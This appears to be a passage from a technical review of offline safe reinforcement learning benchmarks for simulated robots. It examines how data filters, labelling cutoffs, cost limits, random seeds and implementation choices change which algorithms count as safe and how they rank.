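Percentile behaviour cloning, which clones the highest-reward trajectories, is an established method in offline reinforcement learning without safety constraints. With a cost limit, it was unsafe on all 15 tasks and had a higher cost than random selection on 12 of them.

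Selecting the trajectories with the lowest rewards worked better but failed badly on four of the five velocity tasks. On HalfCheetah, the selected trajectories had an average cost of 39.9, compared with 115.4 for the whole dataset, yet the policy trained on them had a cost of 109. Haroon and Fleming explain that low-reward trajectories often show incoherent behaviour, which a cloned policy cannot reproduce. A filter can therefore make the training data much safer without making the policy safer.

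Most surprisingly, cloning only the safe segments led to a higher cost than cloning everything on all ten navigation tasks. On CarButton1, for example, the cost was 80 instead of 43. Haroon and Fleming argue that a robot stays safe through manoeuvres that take many steps, and that cutting trajectories into segments breaks these up.

They also tried to give safe steps more weight in training. When they used the true cost of each step to set the weights, the policies averaged a cost of 235 on HalfCheetah and 169 on Ant. A simple model shows why weighting steps can fail. Suppose an episode has $T$ steps, each with a safe and a risky action. A share $q$ of the trajectories takes only safe actions, and the others take the safe action with probability $p$ at each step. At every step, the share of safe actions in the data is

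$$\bar{p} = q + (1-q)\,p.$$

A policy that clones all the data, and sees only the current step, takes the safe action with probability $\bar{p}$ each time. It gets through the whole episode safely with probability $\bar{p}^{\,T}$. For $q = 0.2$ and $p = 0.7$, $\bar{p}$ is 0.76, and the chance of a safe episode of ten steps is only 6 per cent, although a fifth of the trajectories are entirely safe. If safe actions count $W$ times as much as risky ones, the probability per step rises to

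$$\frac{\bar{p}\,W}{\bar{p}\,W + 1 - \bar{p}}.$$

With $W = 20$, the probability that a step is safe is about 0.984, so an episode is safe 85 per cent of the time over ten steps but almost never over 1,000 steps, the length of most DSRL tasks. Cloning only the entirely safe trajectories gives a policy that is always safe.

Real states contain some information about what happened before, so the model's predictions are too pessimistic. On PointGoal1, Haroon and Fleming did reach a safe cost of 16.4 by making the weights more extreme.

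The model also does not explain why cloning safe segments works so badly. In the model, a segment without cost contains only safe actions, so cloning such segments would work. But in the navigation tasks, a robot can drive towards an obstacle for many steps before it incurs any cost. A filter on segments may keep the approach as "safe" and remove only the collision.

Two filters can make cloning safe on the same number of tasks but not on the same tasks. Haroon and Fleming tried two rules for how many of the best-scoring trajectories to keep, and cloning was safe on 12 tasks with either. On Hopper, the stricter rule, which keeps fewer trajectories, lowered the cost from 33 to 3 and made the policy safe. On Swimmer, it raised the cost from 15 to 59, even though only 14.5 per cent of the selected trajectories were unsafe. They conclude that the stricter rule had removed data that the clone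 needed.

### Retraining other algorithms on filtered data

Haroon and Fleming then gave filtered data to two algorithms other than cloning, CDT and CPL (contrastive preference learning), which trains a policy directly on comparisons between clips.

The study used "certified" selections. Certifying one meant drawing 200 trajectories at random from the dataset, checking whether each exceeded the cost limit, and running a statistical test on those within the selection. The test had at most a 10 per cent chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25 per cent of trajectories were unsafe. Selections passed on four of the 15 tasks: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1.

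With the full data, CDT was safe on five of the 15 tasks and exceeded the limit on all eight Goal and Button tasks. Lowering its cost target to a fifth of the limit did not make it safe on any of those eight. Haroon and Fleming then retrained it on three certified selections for each of the four tasks, with three random seeds per selection. All 36 runs were safe, even though three of the 12 selections had more than 25 per cent unsafe trajectories.

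The evidence that filtering can make CDT safe comes only from the 18 runs on CarGoal1 and PointGoal1, because CDT was already safe on HalfCheetah and Walker2d with the full data. Filtering also sharply reduced CDT's reward. On the main selection for each task, it fell from 26.1 to 7.5 on CarGoal1 and from 20.2 to 5.2 on PointGoal1.

Haroon and Fleming had to switch off the part of CDT that adds artificial training examples, because it does not work on filtered data. To check whether this explained the improvement, they also ran CDT without that part on the full data. Its costs on the two navigation tasks rose to 52 and 47, so the improvement came from the filtering.

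Their tables let us compare how three learners rank on two versions of the data. Each cell gives the reward, with the cost in brackets.

| Task and cost limit | Data | Plain cloning | CDT | CPL | Order under the usual rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 20 | Full | 2,596 (106) | 2,756 (5) | 1,991 (0) | CDT, CPL, cloning |
| HalfCheetah, 20 | Certified | 2,104 (3) | 2,048 (1) | 1,537 (0) | Cloning, CDT, CPL |
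| Walker2d, 20 | Full | 2,698 (10) | 2,712 (1) | 2,722 (17) | CPL, CDT, cloning |
| Walker2d, 20 | Certified | 2,652 (2) | 2,686 (3) | 2,037 (51) | CDT, cloning, CPL |
| CarGoal1, 25 | Full | 15.6 (22.4) | 26.1 (36.9) | 18.3 (24.0) | CPL, cloning, CDT |
| CarGoal1, 25 | Certified | 8.5 (8.4) | 7.5 (6.8) | 9.5 (6.8) | CPL, cloning, CDT |
| PointGoal1, 25 | Full | 17.5 (36.9) | 20.2 (36.8) | 14.2 (40.7) | CDT, cloning, CPL |
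| PointGoal1, 25 | Certified | 7.5 (8.8) | 5.2 (5.4) | 7.4 (9.8) | Cloning, CPL, CDT |

Of the 12 pairs of algorithms, three per task, six reverse. Five of these reversals are weak evidence, because the two algorithms are so close on one version of the data that the reported margins of error could account for their order there. On PointGoal1, for example, CDT ranks above cloning on the full data because its cost is 36.8 instead of 36.9, and both are far over the limit.

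Cloning and CPL on HalfCheetah are the exception. With the full data, CPL is safe and cloning is more than five times over the limit. With the certified selection, both are safe and cloning earns about a third more reward. The comparison is slightly uneven because the cloning scores for certified data are averaged over five runs, each with its own selection, while CDT and CPL shared one.

Filtering can also be unnecessary. Haroon and Fleming repeated some of their experiments on five BulletSafetyGym tasks with a cost limit of 10. On DroneRun, CDT was safe with the full data and earned a reward of 402. Behavior cloning on the full data earned 383 but was unsafe. BC-Safe reduced the cost to zero but earned only 160, and the filter based on learned scores reduced the reward to 42. A benchmark that supplied only filtered data for this task would not show that CDT can learn from the rest.

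### Why an unsafe minority harms some algorithms more

Haroon and Fleming also loosened the certificate to allow up to 40 per cent unsafe trajectories. Eight tasks then passed, and the researchers again took three selections for each. Plain cloning was safe on 22 of the 24 selections, CPL on 17 and CDT on 14. CDT exceeded the limit at least once on every navigation task in the set.

On CarGoal1, the three selections contained 29, 32 and 36 per cent unsafe trajectories. CDT's cost on them was 17, 19 and 36 respectively, while cloning's cost stayed at about 9. On PointGoal1, CDT was less safe when trained on the main selection under the looser certificate than on the full data, with a cost of 41.5 instead of 36.8.

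Their explanation is that cloning averages over the data, so a safe majority outweighs an unsafe minority. CDT targets a high reward, and the trajectories that achieve it are often unsafe.

In a hypothetical selection of 100 trajectories, 30 are unsafe with high reward, 7 are safe with high reward, and 63 are safe with low reward. Cloning learns from all 100, of which 70 per cent are safe. If CDT receives a high reward target, the most relevant examples are the 37 high-reward trajectories, of which 81 per cent are unsafe.

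The labels that Seo and colleagues gave to the DSRL data suggest that real datasets have this property to different degrees. In PointGoal1, 33 per cent of all trajectories are unsafe, but 56 per cent of the performant ones are. In CarGoal1, the difference is only between 46 and 53 per cent. (Their cost cutoff for these tasks is 40, not 25.)

CDT also receives a cost target, which should steer it towards the seven trajectories that are both safe and high-reward. On the Goal and Button tasks, however, changing the target hardly changes its cost, possibly because some recorded robots achieved high reward and low cost only through a lucky starting layout.

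The explanation fits many of the results, but not all. The pattern was reversed on Swimmer, where CDT had a cost of 18 and cloning had a cost of 96 on a selection with 33 per cent unsafe trajectories. On PointGoal2, CDT was safe on the selection with 32 per cent unsafe trajectories and unsafe on the one with 26 per cent. Across 235 pairs of a selection and a cloned policy, the unsafe share accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in cost within tasks, so much of that variation depends on other factors.

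CPL's failures on Walker2d have another cause. Its cost was close to the limit with the full data and rose on the certified selections. Haroon and Fleming attribute the increase to the smaller amount of data, since the selections had about a fifth of the trajectories.

The explanation fits CarRun, one of the BulletSafetyGym tasks, less well. Cloning the full dataset was safe, so the data did not strongly favour unsafe behaviour, but CDT still exceeded the limit. When Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on a certified selection with only 5 per cent unsafe trajectories, one run out of three was still unsafe. A version of cloning that gives more weight to high-reward trajectories was safe on the same selection, so aiming for reward is not enough to make an algorithm unsafe. Haroon and Fleming attribute CDT's unsafe results to the way it extrapolates from its reward target.

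The effect of a filter depends on the algorithm, so an analyst cannot measure how a filter changes the score of plain cloning and then subtract the same amount from the other algorithms' scores.

### Mixing demonstrations in known proportions

A stricter filter usually makes a dataset both safer and smaller. Seo and colleagues separated these effects on six SafetyGymnasium tasks by mixing trajectories from policies with known behaviour. They retrained DexDICE and competing methods on each mixture, so these experiments test how the methods rank.

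The first set of experiments varied the number of safe demonstrations between 2 and 20 while keeping 10 performant ones, and then did the reverse. DexDICE stayed within the limit and had the highest return of the safe methods, except when it had only two safe demonstrations, which were too few to identify safe behaviour. Methods that filter the data and then clone it did not benefit steadily from more performant demonstrations.

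In the second set, they kept 20 demonstrations of each kind and varied their quality. For performant demonstrations, quality is the share that comes from a policy that is also safe, and for safe demonstrations it is the share that comes from a policy with high reward. They tested shares of 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 per cent. The rival methods got much worse as quality fell. DexDICE remained safe until only 5 per cent of the performant demonstrations came from a safe policy.

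DemoDICE-U, which is trained to match how often the experts visit each state and action, was the closest rival to DexDICE. The two methods had similar results as the quality of the performant demonstrations changed, but DexDICE also stayed within the cost limit at all but the lowest quality, so their ranking depends heavily on that limit.

DexDICE's lead is therefore fairly robust to the data mixture on these tasks, with two known exceptions. But the curves average over six tasks, so a method can look safe even if it fails on one or two of them. All six tasks also come from the Velocity and Circle families, so the curves leave out the Goal and Button tasks, where filtering changed CDT's results most visibly.

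### Filters and cutoffs in the relabelled benchmark

The methods compared with DexDICE on the 38 tasks that Seo and colleagues relabelled include two filtered versions of behaviour cloning. FBC copies only the recorded steps that a classifier accepts as safe, and JFBC copies only those that a second classifier also accepts as high-performing. FBC was safe on 19 tasks and JFBC on 3. On the SafetyGymnasium tasks, the second filter raised the average normalised return from 0.13 to 0.59 and the average normalised cost from 1.44 to 2.29. This agrees with Haroon and Fleming's experiments, in which selecting for high reward also failed.

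FBC also shows that filtering single steps does not always fail. On HopperVelocity, it had a return of 0.84 with zero cost, the best result of any safe method, while DexDICE had a return of 0.36.

DexDICE contains a filter that estimates which steps resemble the safe demonstrations. Seo and colleagues replaced it with each of four standard alternatives on 11 tasks and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. DexDICE was safe on all 11 tasks with its own filter, and on seven, three, two and one with the alternatives. One internal choice can therefore matter a lot, but the experiment tests only one method. The comparison may also favour the original filter, because its scores come from the best strictness setting for each task.

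One setting determines what share of the steps in the safe demonstrations the filter may reject. In the main results, Seo and colleagues fix it at 1 per cent, and DexDICE is safe on 31 of the 38 tasks. When they instead pick the best of six values for each task after seeing the test results, it is safe on 36, and its return on HopperVelocity rises from 0.36 to 0.47. They leave these figures out of the main comparison because the other methods were not given the same advantage.

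The labelling cutoffs come first, because they determine which demonstrations the methods receive. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on these cutoffs. In HopperVelocity, 461 of the 2,240 trajectories count as safe under the default cost cutoff of 40, and only about 45 of those are also performant. A stricter cost cutoff would leave fewer safe trajectories and could also shift the reward cutoff.

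Testing DexDICE alone at several cutoffs could show whether it stays safe, but testing the ranking would require including its nine rivals. With five values for each of the two cutoffs, changing one cutoff at a time while keeping the other at its default would require nine datasets per task, or 450 training runs with ten methods and five seeds. Testing every combination would require 25 datasets and 1,250 runs, but it could also reveal rank reversals that occur only when both cutoffs change.

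## How the cost limit changes who counts as safe

Like the labelling cutoffs, the cost limit κ varies widely between studies, even on the same task. Suppose a policy for the HalfCheetah task breaks the speed limit in 15 of an episode's 1,000 steps, so its cost is 15. Published comparisons on this task have used cost limits of 5, 10 and 20, and DSRL averages results over limits of 20, 40 and 80. The policy fails at 5 and 10, passes at 20, and passes easily in DSRL.

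### A pass mark that also selects data

For BC-Safe, the cost limit determines both which trajectories the policy trains on and whether the resulting policy counts as safe. A lower limit therefore gives BC-Safe safer but fewer examples, and also makes the test harder to pass. The net effect depends on how well the policy copies its data. Suppose the selected trajectories have an average cost of half the limit, and copying errors add 4. At a limit of 40, the policy's cost is 24 and its normalised cost is 0.6. At a limit of 5, the same copying errors bring its cost to 6.5 and its normalised cost to 1.3, which makes it unsafe.

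*Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo et al., 2025) tested BC-Safe under two cost-limit conventions: DSRL's average over three limits, and a single limit of 10 for SafetyGymnasium tasks and 5 for the rest. Of the 26 tasks that appear in both comparisons, BC-Safe was safe on 22 under the average and 16 under the single limits. The whole net drop came from SafetyGymnasium, where the number of safe tasks fell from nine out of nine to three. The limit may not be the only cause, because the stricter comparison also replaced the simpler policy network with a diffusion model.

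Algorithms that estimate future costs face a further complication, because they usually train on discounted costs. A cost that arises $t$ steps into the episode counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, with γ = 0.99 in the experiments of Kim and colleagues. Scoring, however, gives every step the same weight. Kim and colleagues, like the builders of DSRL, convert the limit by assuming that costs are spread evenly over the $H$ steps of an episode. As a limit on the discounted total, this gives

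$$\kappa_\gamma = \frac{\kappa}{H}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{H+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

For an episode of 1,000 steps, a scoring limit of 20 becomes a training limit of about 2 on discounted cost. This conversion fails when costs come late. A policy with a cost of 40 spread over the last 100 steps has a discounted cost of about 0.003, so it easily meets the training limit despite having twice the cost permitted in scoring.

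### The conventions in use

Earlier studies tested each algorithm at one cost limit. Liu and colleagues wanted to see how well algorithms adapt to several, so they used a procedure they call "Constraint Variation Evaluation". They compare the resulting average to summary measures such as the area under a curve.

Later work often uses one much lower limit, usually following FISOR, a method that Zheng and colleagues published in 2024. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adopts FISOR's limits of 10 and 5 for its method, FOCAL. Both methods estimate from the data whether a state is feasible, meaning that some policy could avoid all further violations from there. FOCAL learns to increase reward in feasible states and to reduce violations in infeasible ones. This training does not use the limit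 κ, which serves only to judge whether the trained policy counts as safe.

In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) argue that research has neglected applications that need low cost limits, such as industrial processes and energy systems, where the tolerance for violations is small. Their method, O3SRL, aims at a given limit. They criticise FISOR for minimising cost instead, which keeps it safe but earns little reward.

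SB-TRPO, which learns by acting in the simulator, aims for zero cost. With a cost limit of κ = 0, a policy counts as unsafe if it commits a single violation in any test episode.

Other researchers choose a cost limit for each task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses limits from 5 to 40 within SafetyGymnasium alone.

| Comparison | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
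|---|---|---|---|
| DSRL | Average over 20, 40 and 80 | Average over 10, 20 and 40 | Average over 10, 20 and 40 |
| FISOR and FOCAL | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Kim and colleagues, main comparison | Average over 20, 40 and 80 | Average over 10, 20 and 40 | Average over 10, 20 and 40 |
| Kim and colleagues, strict comparison | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Haroon and Fleming | 20 for velocity tasks, 25 for navigation | 10 | Not included |
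| Li and colleagues | 5 for running tasks, 20, 35 or 40 for navigation | Not included | Not included |

FISOR and FOCAL set their limits at half the lowest limits in DSRL, so a policy can meet all three DSRL limits and still exceed the stricter ones.

### What averaging over limits hides

A BulletSafetyGym policy with a cost of 15 at every limit would have a normalised cost of 1.5 at a limit of 10, 0.75 at 20 and 0.375 at 40. The mean is 0.875, so the policy would count as safe under DSRL even though its cost exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

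For a fixed policy with cost $C$, the average simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{C}{10}+\frac{C}{20}+\frac{C}{40}\right)\approx\frac{C}{17.1}.$$

For BC-All, which ignores the cost limit, averaging over the three limits is the same as applying a single limit of 17.1, their harmonic mean. For SafetyGymnasium, the equivalent limit is 34.3. Neither number appears in the DSRL settings, but these limits determine whether BC-All counts as safe.

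Most of the other algorithms behave differently at each limit, so averaging their normalised costs is not equivalent to using any single limit. An algorithm with normalised costs of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.5 passes with a mean of 0.97, although it fails at one limit. An algorithm with a cost of 0.97 at every limit gets the same mean without failing at any. An algorithm with costs of 0.9, 0.9 and 1.3 fails with a mean of 1.03, although it meets two of the three limits, just as the first algorithm does.

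The reward average adds to the problem because it fully counts reward that an algorithm earned while breaking a limit. An algorithm that exceeds a cost limit of 10 but stays well below a limit of 40 can combine the reward of the first policy with the low normalised cost of the second.

Averaging over the limits serves Liu and colleagues' purpose, since an algorithm that works at only one limit will tend to score badly. But a multiverse analysis can treat each limit as a separate option and show at which limits an algorithm fails. The runs already exist, so the only extra work is reporting three results instead of one.

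### Reading one set of scores against two limits

Under the usual ranking rule, raising the cost limit reverses the order of two policies at most once, provided the policies themselves stay the same. A policy with both more reward and more cost than another ranks first when the limit is at or above its own cost, and second otherwise. If it has more reward and less cost, it ranks first at every limit.

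It follows that lowering the limit can only reverse a pair if both policies were safe before.

Keswani and colleagues report the reward and normalised cost of FOCAL and CDT on 26 DSRL tasks, and their results show how much the cost limit can matter. Multiplying the normalised costs by 10 or 5 gives the average costs, which readers can compare with the equivalent DSRL limits of 34.3 and 17.1.

| Limits applied to the same scores | FOCAL ranks first | CDT ranks first | Tied |
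|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 5 | 20 tasks | 5 tasks | 1 task |
| 34.3 and 17.1 | 12 tasks | 12 tasks | 2 tasks |

FOCAL's large lead over CDT disappears when the cost limit is raised. On the Swimmer task, for instance, FOCAL earns a normalised reward of 0.13 with no cost, while CDT earns 0.67 with a cost of 14.7. FOCAL ranks first at a limit of 10 because CDT exceeds it, but CDT would rank first at a limit of 15.

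This rescoring probably understates the effect, because CDT received a cost target for the strict limits and might have earned more reward with a looser one. FOCAL has no cost target to loosen. It is safe on all 26 tasks under both sets of limits, while CDT remains unsafe on four even under the looser limits.

Some leads are less sensitive to the cost limit. In the two comparisons by Kim and colleagues, their own method, CORSDICE, ranks above BC-Safe on 21 of the 26 shared tasks under either convention, and the order reverses on only three. CORSDICE was safe on every task in both comparisons, so a stricter limit could not lower its rank. However, the results for the strict limits come from diffusion versions of both algorithms.

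### Counting rank reversals between papers

Rescoring leaves out the limit's second role, its effect on training. Comparing the DSRL results with those of Keswani and colleagues includes this effect, and the comparison is possible because the two papers share five baselines: BC-All, CDT, BCQ-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE. The five baselines form ten pairs per task, or 170 pairs across the 17 robot tasks that both papers cover. Ranking the baselines on each task by the usual rule gives the following counts.

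| Suite | Pairs | Reversed | Reversed, with both algorithms safe in DSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium, 9 tasks | 90 | 15 | 1 |
| BulletSafetyGym, 8 tasks | 80 | 16 | 5 |
| Total | 170 | 31 | 6 |

About 18 per cent of the pairs reverse, and the leading algorithm changes on six tasks. (CDT and CPQ tie on DroneCircle under the strict limit, and the count leaves that pair out.)

CarRun is the clearest case of a reversal that the cost limit could explain. In the DSRL results, four of the five algorithms are safe on CarRun, and COptiDICE ranks fourth because its reward, 0.87, is the lowest of the four. When the limit is 5, the other three exceed it. COptiDICE still has zero cost and a similar reward, 0.92, and moves from fourth to first.

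Averaging over tasks hides most of these changes. Ranking the five algorithms by their average scores on BulletSafetyGym gives the same order under both conventions, except that BC-All and BCQ-Lag, which have nearly equal costs, swap the last two places.

Applying a stricter limit to the same trained policies cannot explain the other 25 reversals, because at least one algorithm in each pair was already unsafe in DSRL. One possible cause is that the algorithms were retrained for the lower limit. Kim and colleagues ran several algorithms at each of the three DSRL limits and found that some baselines responded erratically, sometimes incurring higher costs under a stricter limit. CORSDICE's cost decreased as the limit was lowered.

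The other possible cause is that the papers differ in more than the limit. BC-All provides a check because it never uses the limit. If only the limit differed, BC-All's average cost would be the same in both papers, and its normalised cost would be 3.43 times as high under the strict convention (the ratio of 34.3 to 10 and of 17.1 to 5). The actual ratio ranges from 0.6 on Swimmer to 5.7 on CarRun, and it is within a fifth of 3.43 on only six of the 17 tasks. Something other than the limit must have changed on HalfCheetah, where the published scores imply an average cost of about 449 in DSRL and 179 in the FOCAL paper.

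The main comparison by Kim and colleagues is a useful control because it averages over the same cost limits as DSRL. BC-All, BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE appear in all three papers, which gives 51 algorithm-task pairs on the 17 tasks.

| Compared with DSRL | Limits | Pairs reversed out of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues | Stricter | 14 |
| Kim and colleagues | Same | 25 |

More pairs reverse when the limits stay the same than when they change. Kim and colleagues trained for a million updates instead of 100,000, used five random seeds instead of three, and tuned every method's settings. They also reported the safe agent with the highest return, or the least unsafe agent if none was safe, so the limit affected which results appeared in the table. Any of these differences might explain the 25 reversals.

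The 31 reversals between DSRL and the FOCAL paper are therefore a poor estimate of the cost limit's effect. They also reflect differences in implementation, which could exaggerate that effect or cancel some of it out. The comparison of FOCAL with CDT involves fewer algorithms but is better evidence, because only the pass mark changes.

Adding more papers may help less than it seems. The CDT scores in the strict comparison by Kim and colleagues match those of Keswani and colleagues on all 24 tasks the tables share. Kim and colleagues state that they copied their scores from the FISOR paper. An analyst who treated the two tables as separate replications would count the same runs twice.

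### One limit for every task

Li and colleagues tested algorithms with the same cost limit on every task. The algorithms all learn by acting in the simulator. PPO-Lag has access to the true costs and serves as a reference. The other three, RLSF, PPO-BT and Li and colleagues' own PbCRL, learn what is unsafe from feedback on recorded behaviour.

In the main experiments, the cost limit was 5 for three running tasks, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. Li and colleagues argue that using the same limit for every task would be uninformative, because a loose limit makes easy tasks trivial and a tight one makes hard tasks infeasible. To support this, they repeated the experiments with a limit of 20 for all tasks. Each cell below gives the return, with the cost in brackets.

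| Algorithm | Push, limit 35 | Push, limit 20 | Button, limit 40 | Button, limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 4.77 (36.2) | 1.81 (19.8) | 8.96 (38.3) | 2.62 (18.5) |
| PbCRL | 3.20 (34.9) | 1.77 (20.7) | 8.73 (37.5) | 1.78 (19.1) |
| RLSF | 1.07 (20.1) | 0.73 (14.4) | −2.01 (4.3) | −2.73 (3.4) |
| PPO-BT | 4.09 (41.9) | 1.90 (28.2) | 9.01 (50.8) | 1.97 (25.7) |

Li and colleagues conclude that returns on Push and Button fell to near zero for all methods, so the methods' capabilities could not be told apart. The returns did fall sharply, by 62 per cent on Push and 71 per cent on Button for PPO-Lag. Three of the four algorithms ended up with almost the same return on Push.

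The costs still differ, so "indistinguishable" is too strong. PPO-BT exceeds the uniform limit on both tasks, by 41 per cent on Push and 29 per cent on Button, while RLSF stays well below it. On Button, the usual ranking rule gives the same order at both limits: PPO-Lag, PbCRL, RLSF and PPO-BT. On Push, PbCRL drops from first place to third, but only because its cost is 20.7. PPO-Lag and PbCRL both tend to use all the cost they are allowed, so they finish close to the limit and a small error can put them on either side of it.

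The evidence that a loose limit makes easy tasks trivial is weaker. Raising the limit from 5 to 20 on the running tasks increased PPO-Lag's return by 7 per cent on HalfCheetah, 6 per cent on Humanoid and less than 1 per cent on Walker2d. PPO-Lag's cost rose to about 20 on all three, so it still used the whole allowance. PPO-BT exceeded the limit on all three, so the limit was still a test, even if meeting it reduces return only slightly.

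Differences in what cost measures and in episode length are also reasons to set limits by task. One unit of cost is a step above the speed limit in the running tasks and a collision in the navigation tasks, so a cost of 20 may not be equally bad in both. Episodes are shorter in BulletSafetyGym than in SafetyGymnasium, so the same limit would allow more violations per step in BulletSafetyGym.

The main objection to limits that rise with difficulty is that they permit the most harm where safety is hardest to achieve. A robot that passes on Button may collide twice as often as one that passes on Goal, and someone working next to it would hardly accept the task's difficulty as an excuse. If no algorithm can do useful work on Button with a cost of 20, a limit of 40 hides that important result.

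Task-specific limits also give researchers more freedom. Li and colleagues say that their limits rise with difficulty, but they give no formula for choosing 35 for Push rather than 30 or 40. With six tasks and three plausible limits for each, there are 729 possible sets of limits. The choice can matter even if a researcher does not try them all, as in the garden of forking paths.

A fixed rule for setting the limit would remove much of this freedom while still letting the limit vary with the difficulty of the task. Researchers could, for example, set each limit at a tenth of the cost of a policy trained for reward alone. The rule would need to specify how to train that policy, because a better-trained one might take more risks and so raise the limit for every method. In offline benchmarks, a percentile of the recorded costs would be easier to compute, but it would depend on how the dataset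 was filtered, because removing some of the safe trajectories raises the percentile and lets more harmful policies count as safe.

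## Seeds, implementations and tuning in reinforcement learning replications

DSRL and the main comparison by Kim and colleagues use the same tasks and cost limits, yet 25 of the 51 pairs of algorithms change order between the two. A filter or a labelling cutoff therefore matters only if it changes the results more than seeds, code and tuning already do.

### The record from 2018 to 2021

A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random draws, such as the initial weights of a neural network and the exploratory actions it tries. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm called TRPO ten times on the HalfCheetah running task, changing only the seed each time. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages looked like the results of two different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = .0016.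 Many papers at the time reported five runs or fewer.

Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking split shows that such a result is possible, but not how often it occurs. Henderson and colleagues also compared several public implementations of TRPO and of another algorithm, DDPG, with matched settings. Scores differed markedly between codebases, so readers cannot tell from a baseline's name what performance to expect.

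*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared TRPO with its successor, PPO, to study the effect of implementation details. Both algorithms limit how far one update can change the policy, and PPO does this by clipping the update. The researchers listed nine details in the standard PPO code that are unrelated to clipping, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during training. They then removed these details from PPO and added them to TRPO.

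| Average reward | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 586 | 2,791 |
| TRPO with the code details | 1,030 | 3,050 |
| PPO without the code details | 674 | 2,735 |
| PPO with the code details | 806 | 3,292 |

On Humanoid, the usual comparison is between PPO with the implementation details and TRPO without them, and PPO scores 220 higher. When both algorithms have the details, TRPO scores 224 higher. On Walker2d, PPO leads only if both have them. It would therefore be wrong to credit clipping, rather than these details, for PPO's success.

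In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined the statistics used on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games on which papers usually reported only a handful of runs. They trained several published algorithms 100 times per game, then drew small subsets of those runs to see what a paper with fewer runs would have reported. The median score across games, the usual summary, varied so much between subsets that conclusions based on a single number often disagreed with a fuller analysis. They recommended reporting intervals and a more stable average, which is described at the end of this section.

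### How much seeds matter in safe reinforcement learning

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study for safe reinforcement learning. The CRAX benchmark runs simulated robot tasks on graphics processors, which made it fast enough to train eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds per combination, or 1,280 runs in all.

Averaged over tasks, the margin of error (half the width of a 95 per cent confidence interval) was about 90 per cent of the mean score with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. With ten seeds it was around 30 per cent on the hardest tasks but only about 5 per cent on the easiest. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did, because the first three runs happened to give similar scores. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore poor evidence that a task is stable.

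The usual formula explains much of this pattern. For $n$ runs with standard deviation $s$, the margin is

$$\frac{t_{n-1}\,s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $t_{n-1}$ is a factor that allows for having estimated $s$ from few runs. This comes to 2.48$s$ for three runs, 1.24$s$ for five and 0.72$s$ for ten.

DSRL uses three seeds and reports no margins of error in its results tables. CDT's average cost of 1.04 on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks therefore comes from 24 training runs. If those runs vary as much as the ones in CRAX, with a standard deviation of about 16 per cent of the mean (40 divided by 2.48), the average has a margin of error of about 0.07. The excess of 0.04 that puts CDT behind BC-Safe would be smaller than that margin.

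This is a rough estimate. The algorithms in CRAX learn by acting, so a new seed also changes the data they collect. In offline learning the data stay fixed, and the seed only affects things like the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

Offline results still vary, but how much they vary differs greatly between methods. In the five-seed experiments of Seo and colleagues, plain behaviour cloning had a normalised cost of 2.93 ± 0.09 on PointButton1. TraC, which sorts trajectories into desirable and undesirable ones before training, had a cost of 1.81 ± 1.31 on the same task. A single margin for the whole benchmark would be much too wide for cloning and much too narrow for TraC.

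Seo and colleagues partly account for this when they count wins. A method within one standard error of the best safe method shares first place with it. On the 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks, their ten methods have 31 wins in total.

The test episodes add noise of their own. If $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\sigma_e$ the standard deviation between episodes of one policy, the standard error with $n$ seeds and $m$ episodes per seed is

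$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}}.$$

In an invented case with $\sigma_s = 5$ and $\sigma_e = 20$, three seeds with 20 episodes each, as in DSRL, give a standard error of 3.9. Ten times as many episodes reduce it only to 3.0, whereas ten seeds with 20 episodes each reduce it to 2.1. Extra episodes take little compute, but they cannot make up for too few training runs.

### One algorithm in several implementations

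Safe reinforcement learning has its own dispute about code, over constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a 2017 algorithm that tries to keep every update within the cost limit. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced the Safety Gym tasks, found that CPO failed to meet the limit on nearly all of them, while simpler methods with a Lagrange multiplier generally met it. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO. Achiam was also the first author of the paper that proposed CPO, so the result is unlikely to reflect carelessness or unfamiliarity with the algorithm.

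Liu and colleagues cite the same results but blame the implementation. They argue that the CPO code in Safety Gym fell short on Safety Gym's own benchmark, and that many papers that adopted such code reported weak results because of it. They reimplemented the algorithms for FSRL, the package that trained the experts behind DSRL, and report better safety on most tasks with suitable settings.

If Liu and colleagues are right, some of the methods that beat CPO after 2019 beat a faulty implementation of it. If Ray and colleagues are right, CPO itself is weak and the comparisons were fair. Liu and colleagues give no side-by-side scores with their claim, and they changed both the code and the settings, so their experience does not show which change mattered. To find out, someone would have to run both codebases on the same tasks, with the same tuning effort for each.

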